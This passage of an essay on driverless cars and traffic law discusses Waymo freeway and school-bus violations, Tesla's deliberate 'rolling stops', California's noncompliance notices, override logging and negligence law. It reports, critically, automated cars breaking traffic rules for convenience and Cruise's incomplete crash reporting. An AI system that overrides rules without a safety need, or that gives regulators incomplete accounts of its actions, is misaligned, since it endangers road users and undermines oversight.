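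The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, at first proposed detailed requirements for recognising emergency vehicles. Commenters objected that a car should not have to identify every type of fire engine and patrol car. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department agreed, and manufacturers now certify that their cars detect active emergency vehicles and respond as the Vehicle Code requires. This is sensible, since an ambulance crew needs the car to move, however its software labels the ambulance.

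### Closed lanes and police orders

The case closest to a machine ranking norms wrongly involves Waymo's freeway service. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended its freeway trips and recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles. The recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), gives two causes, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and failing to recognise the construction zone.

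The first cause is a norm conflict that the software resolved badly. Cones close a lane to protect the people working in it. A car that crosses them to avoid a drifting lorry has a safety reason, but it may be risking hitting a worker at freeway speed to avoid a possible scrape. A planner that gives hazards in the traffic a high weight and cones a low one will take that risk too readily. The second cause is a perception failure. Waymo joined the two with "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the cars misjudged the closed lane and how many never noticed that it was closed.

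Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cruisers on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, holding back all lanes so that debris could be cleared from the road. Several officers had to block the car with their cruisers before it stayed behind them.

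On Interstate 280, the officers' order and the danger of the debris both required the car to stay back. The car may not have recognised a police cruiser's slow weaving across the lanes as an order. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo later filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where a person directs traffic. The second followed a collision involving an officer directing traffic. Under traffic codes, an officer's directions override a traffic light, but a car cannot apply that rule if it does not recognise the officer's gestures.

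### Rules broken for convenience

From October 2020, Tesla deliberately allowed test versions of its Full Self-Driving system to make "rolling stops", passing through junctions with stop signs on every side without halting. It recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles in early 2022, after meetings with the federal safety regulator. According to the recall notice, the driver had to have enabled the feature, the car could be moving at no more than 5.6 miles per hour, and all the roads had to have a speed limit of 30 or less. The system also needed a clear view and had to detect no relevant vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians.

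These conditions form an exception much like the ones that logicians attach to traffic rules, and they made the manoeuvre fairly safe. Tesla knew of no crash caused by it. But the conditions did not require a danger that stopping would have made worse. For example, a full stop can surprise a driver who is following too closely, but the system did not check for such a driver. The car rolled through to save a second or two and to drive more like people do. No more important norm was at stake, so this was a choice of convenience rather than an override. Tesla had also approved the exception by itself.

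Parking is a similar case on a larger scale. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and 4,131 in the first half of 2026 and a few weeks beyond. That is about 80 a week in 2025 and 145 a week in 2026. The fleet was growing, so each car was not necessarily parking worse.

Waymo could defend some of these stops on safety grounds. About a quarter of the tickets since the start of 2025 were for stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses, and letting passengers out in an empty bus bay is safer than in a traffic lane. But 577 tickets came from one stretch of road near Pier 39, and the company could have sent its cars to a lawful spot nearby once it noticed the pattern. The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 each, which a large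 company can pay as a routine expense instead of changing where its cars stop.

Waymo's trouble with school buses looks more like a failure to interpret the scene. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo car drove round a stopped bus. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop arm were out of the car's view. In Austin, the school district counted at least 19 violations that autumn, some of them after Waymo had changed its software. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. Passing the buses protected nobody, and there is no sign that Waymo intended it.

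These cases are a poor guide to how well machines handle true conflicts, because bad driving is much more visible than justified rule-breaking. A car that crosses a line to avoid a crash does not usually prompt a recall notice or a viral video. The Waymo car that swerved round a fallen scooter rider is one of the few such cases on film. Popular Science mentions a CNN analysis that found hundreds of driverless cars running red lights, ignoring road closures and making other dangerous moves, while Waymo alone carries passengers on more than half a million trips a week. Those figures do not give a violation rate, because the number of unfilmed violations is unknown.

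### California's notices of noncompliance

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over. They could not issue a ticket, because California wrote its citations for licensed human drivers. Assembly Bill 1777, which the state had passed the year before, was meant to close this gap, and the DMV's rules under it took effect on 1 July 2026.

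In California, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law may now issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer. A DMV spokesperson explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* that the manufacturer is the one that can correct the car's behaviour. Identifying the responsible company is simple while a few companies both build the technology and run the fleets. But Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Popular Science that one company might in future develop the driving system, another install it and a third buy the cars.

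After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration documents or hands it to a company representative. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours. The officer records the alleged violation, its time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the automated system was driving. An officer who believes that the car put somebody at risk can also ask for a priority review. The rules set these deadlines for the company:

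| Event | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It receives a notice | Pass it to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 with priority review |
| An emergency official calls | Answer with someone who knows the car's situation | 30 seconds |
| An emergency official closes an area | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area | 2 minutes |
| A driverless car becomes immobilised | Include it in a summary report | Every quarter |

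The third of these duties is called emergency geofencing, because the official draws a boundary on a map. The text requires the company to send the instruction within two minutes. Several news reports say that the cars must be out of the area by then, but the text doesn't require this, and a car stuck behind a fire engine may take much longer. The official decides how long the closure lasts. An earlier draft would have kept it in force until the agency lifted it, but San Francisco pointed out that this would give busy dispatchers another task.

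The notices carry no fine or penalty points. The DMV reviews the incident and decides what the company must fix, and it can restrict or suspend the company's permit if the problem continues. Matthew Raifman, a transport researcher at Berkeley, compares this in Popular Science to how regulators treat a power plant that exceeds its pollution permit. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argues in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but a record of violations lets the DMV act on a pattern.

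The DMV's treatment of Waymo shows how much stronger that power is than a fine. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states.

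It is unclear whether the notices contributed to that decision. The published reasons mention incidents but not notices, and there seems to be no public count of the notices officers have issued, so it is too early to say whether the notices change how companies program their cars.

The number may also prove a poor measure. In comments on the draft rules, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA, 2025) warned that the form relied heavily on written description but left officers little room to write. Officers who find a form awkward will use it less. The agency also wanted companies to report citations from speed and red-light cameras. The adopted section on notices covers only violations that an officer observes, so a car caught running a red light only by a camera need not receive one.

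Under California's Senate Bill 1246, local authorities will be able to fine a company whose cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*, 2026). *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026) gives the maximum fine as $10,000 and the starting year as 2028. San Francisco had been considering its own fines since July (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

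The 30-minute threshold is far too long to be a measure of harm. Someone whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes, and a car that delays an ambulance for ten minutes may do more harm than one that blocks an empty fire lane for an hour. The threshold makes more sense as a way to penalize a company that fails to send anyone to move its car. For shorter delays, the main sanction is still the DMV's power to restrict permits.

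### Does California accept a safety reason?

California's rules contain an exception for safety, though not in the section on notices. To get a permit, a manufacturer must certify that its system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local traffic laws "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the car's occupants or other road users. A company can therefore truthfully certify a car that is designed to cross a double line to avoid a pile of timber.

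The wording is broader than most versions of the necessity defence. It does not require an imminent danger, and it does not require the harm avoided to be greater than the harm risked. Read literally, it would cover a car that made its passengers slightly safer by putting a cyclist in slightly more danger. The word "necessary" probably rules out Tesla's rolling stops, since a car can nearly always come to a halt at a stop sign without endangering anyone. (Full Self-Driving is in any case a driver-assistance system, and these rules do not apply to those.)

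Waymo's freeway recall is a better test of the exception. A company could argue that a car which entered a closed lane to escape another hazard did so to enhance safety. The counterargument is that driving at speed towards people on foot made the situation more dangerous, so the exception did not apply. The DMV would have to compare the two dangers in each incident, and the exception provides no standard for doing so.

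The rules treat heavy lorries more carefully. If a detour would take a driverless lorry onto a road closed to vehicles of its height or weight, the manufacturer must ensure that the lorry can park legally while somebody checks whether it may lawfully and safely take the detour. The lorry may use an alternative route only if it has to keep moving for safety, and never for a commercial reason. This condition distinguishes overrides needed for safety from choices made for convenience, and the DMV could usefully add it to the general exception.

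The section on notices does not address justification, so an officer who sees a car cross a double line may issue a notice even if the car was avoiding timber. The section also includes no procedure for the company to contest the notice. The officer can decide not to write one, and the DMV can decide that nothing needs fixing. That discretion will probably produce the right result in the timber case. But a company cannot tell in advance how the DMV will treat a less obvious case, and other companies cannot learn from decisions the DMV does not publish.

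A simple improvement would be to add a space on the form for any visible hazard. The officer is often the only independent witness and may have seen the debris, swerving lorry or child that the car was avoiding.

### What the car must record

A driverless car in California must carry a recorder that stores its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The company has to keep the data for three years, in a form that nobody can alter. This requirement was designed for crashes and does not suit overrides well. If a car crosses the line and misses the timber, there is no collision, so the requirement does not oblige the company to keep the data.

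The company need not report the manoeuvre either. Manufacturers of fully driverless cars have to report collisions, immobilised vehicles, miles driven and the notices they receive. A successful override that no officer saw falls into none of these categories. The DMV will hear about the overrides that went wrong, so it may conclude that overrides are more dangerous than they are. It will also miss cases where only luck prevented a collision, such as when a car swerved to avoid a plastic bag and the opposite lane happened to be empty.

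A record of the thirty seconds before impact can also miss important events, since Cruise's car dragged the woman after hitting her. Records are also of little use if the company can choose which part the regulator sees. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits the month of the crash, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the car's safety, and the DMV and Cruise disagreed about whether Cruise had shown officials the whole video. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with the federal regulator over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

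To judge an override, an investigator would need to know:

- what the sensors detected, and how certain the software was about it
- which rule the car broke, and which danger it was avoiding
- what other manoeuvres it considered, and what it expected each to lead to
- its speed, the braking it believed it had available, and the commands it gave
- any exchange with a remote operator, and the version of the software
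- everything it did until it was driving lawfully again.

The DMV can already demand much of this after a notice, including video, speeds, distances and steering commands. Its list of examples does not include the alternatives the car rejected, which matter because an override is justified only if every lawful option was worse.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second when the timber lands 25 metres ahead. If it can brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 28.6 metres to stop (20² ÷ 14) and would hit the timber at about 7 metres per second, so crossing the line looks justified. But if the tyres had enough grip to brake at 8.5 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped in 23.5 metres, before reaching the timber. The case for the override therefore depends on an estimate of grip that no camera outside the car could capture. If the log contains only the video and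 the steering angle, an investigator cannot tell whether the swerve was necessary.

The log should also show that the car used the estimate at the time. A company that calculates the available grip a week later, after learning of a complaint, has an obvious interest in the result. A regulator should also be able to review overrides that nobody complained about. Requiring companies to keep a record of every override and submit a random sample would be much cheaper than requiring them to report them all, and would give the DMV a first estimate of how often its safety exception helps.

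### When somebody sues

A notice records an allegation, and a person whom a driverless car injures still has to prove her case in court. In American law, she will often rely on a doctrine called negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness without further argument. California applies a milder version. Its Evidence Code presumes that someone was careless if four things are true:

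1. They broke a statute, ordinance or regulation.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The law was meant to prevent injuries of that kind.
4. The injured person belongs to the group that the law was meant to protect.

If a car crosses a double line to avoid timber and hits an oncoming motorcyclist, all four conditions hold, because the line is there to prevent head-on collisions. A passenger who strained her neck in the swerve would have a weaker claim under this doctrine, since the line was not painted to protect people from sharp steering. The parking tickets would rarely matter, because stopping illegally in a bus bay does not usually cause anyone's injury. A car in a bike lane is different, because it forces cyclists into the traffic.

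The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done in the circumstances. A classic example is *Tedla v Ellman*, which New York's highest court decided in 1939. A brother and sister were walking along a highway at night. The law required pedestrians to keep to the side facing the traffic, but that traffic was very heavy, so they walked on the other side. A car hit them from behind and killed the brother. The driver argued that the two had been negligent because they had broken the law. The court disagreed because obeying the law would have put them in greater danger.

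American courts recognise several such excuses, and two of them bear on overrides. One covers a sudden emergency that the defendant did not create. Like duress of circumstances, it suits a frightened driver better than a company that planned the manoeuvre in advance. The other applies when obeying the law would have been more dangerous than breaking it, as in *Tedla*. It does not depend on anyone's state of mind, so it extends naturally to machines. A company relying on it would need the kind of records described above, and would lose if the log showed that the car could have stopped.

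Obeying the rule does not protect the company either. Courts generally treat a traffic law as the minimum that care requires. If the car stayed in its lane and hit the timber while the other lane was empty, an injured passenger could argue that any sensible driver would have crossed into it. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid lawsuits by banning overrides, although juries may be more forgiving of a car that kept to the rules.

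She could also sue over the product's design. California's Supreme Court held in *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978) that a plaintiff can succeed by showing that the design caused her injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The court would then examine the policy behind the swerve, including how many false alarms the manufacturer accepted and how much evidence it required before a car left its lane. A manufacturer that set its threshold by guesswork would struggle to defend it, even if the individual swerve was reasonable.

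A patrol robot that opens a door marked "Keep closed" has usually broken no statute, so an injured person would have to prove ordinary carelessness. But if a fire code requires the door to stay shut, and smoke comes through it and injures people on the stairs, that is the kind of injury the code was meant to prevent. The owner would then have to show that leaving the caller behind the door was riskier than opening it. A recording of the call and a reading from the robot's heat sensor would be the best evidence, if the robot stored them before opening the door.
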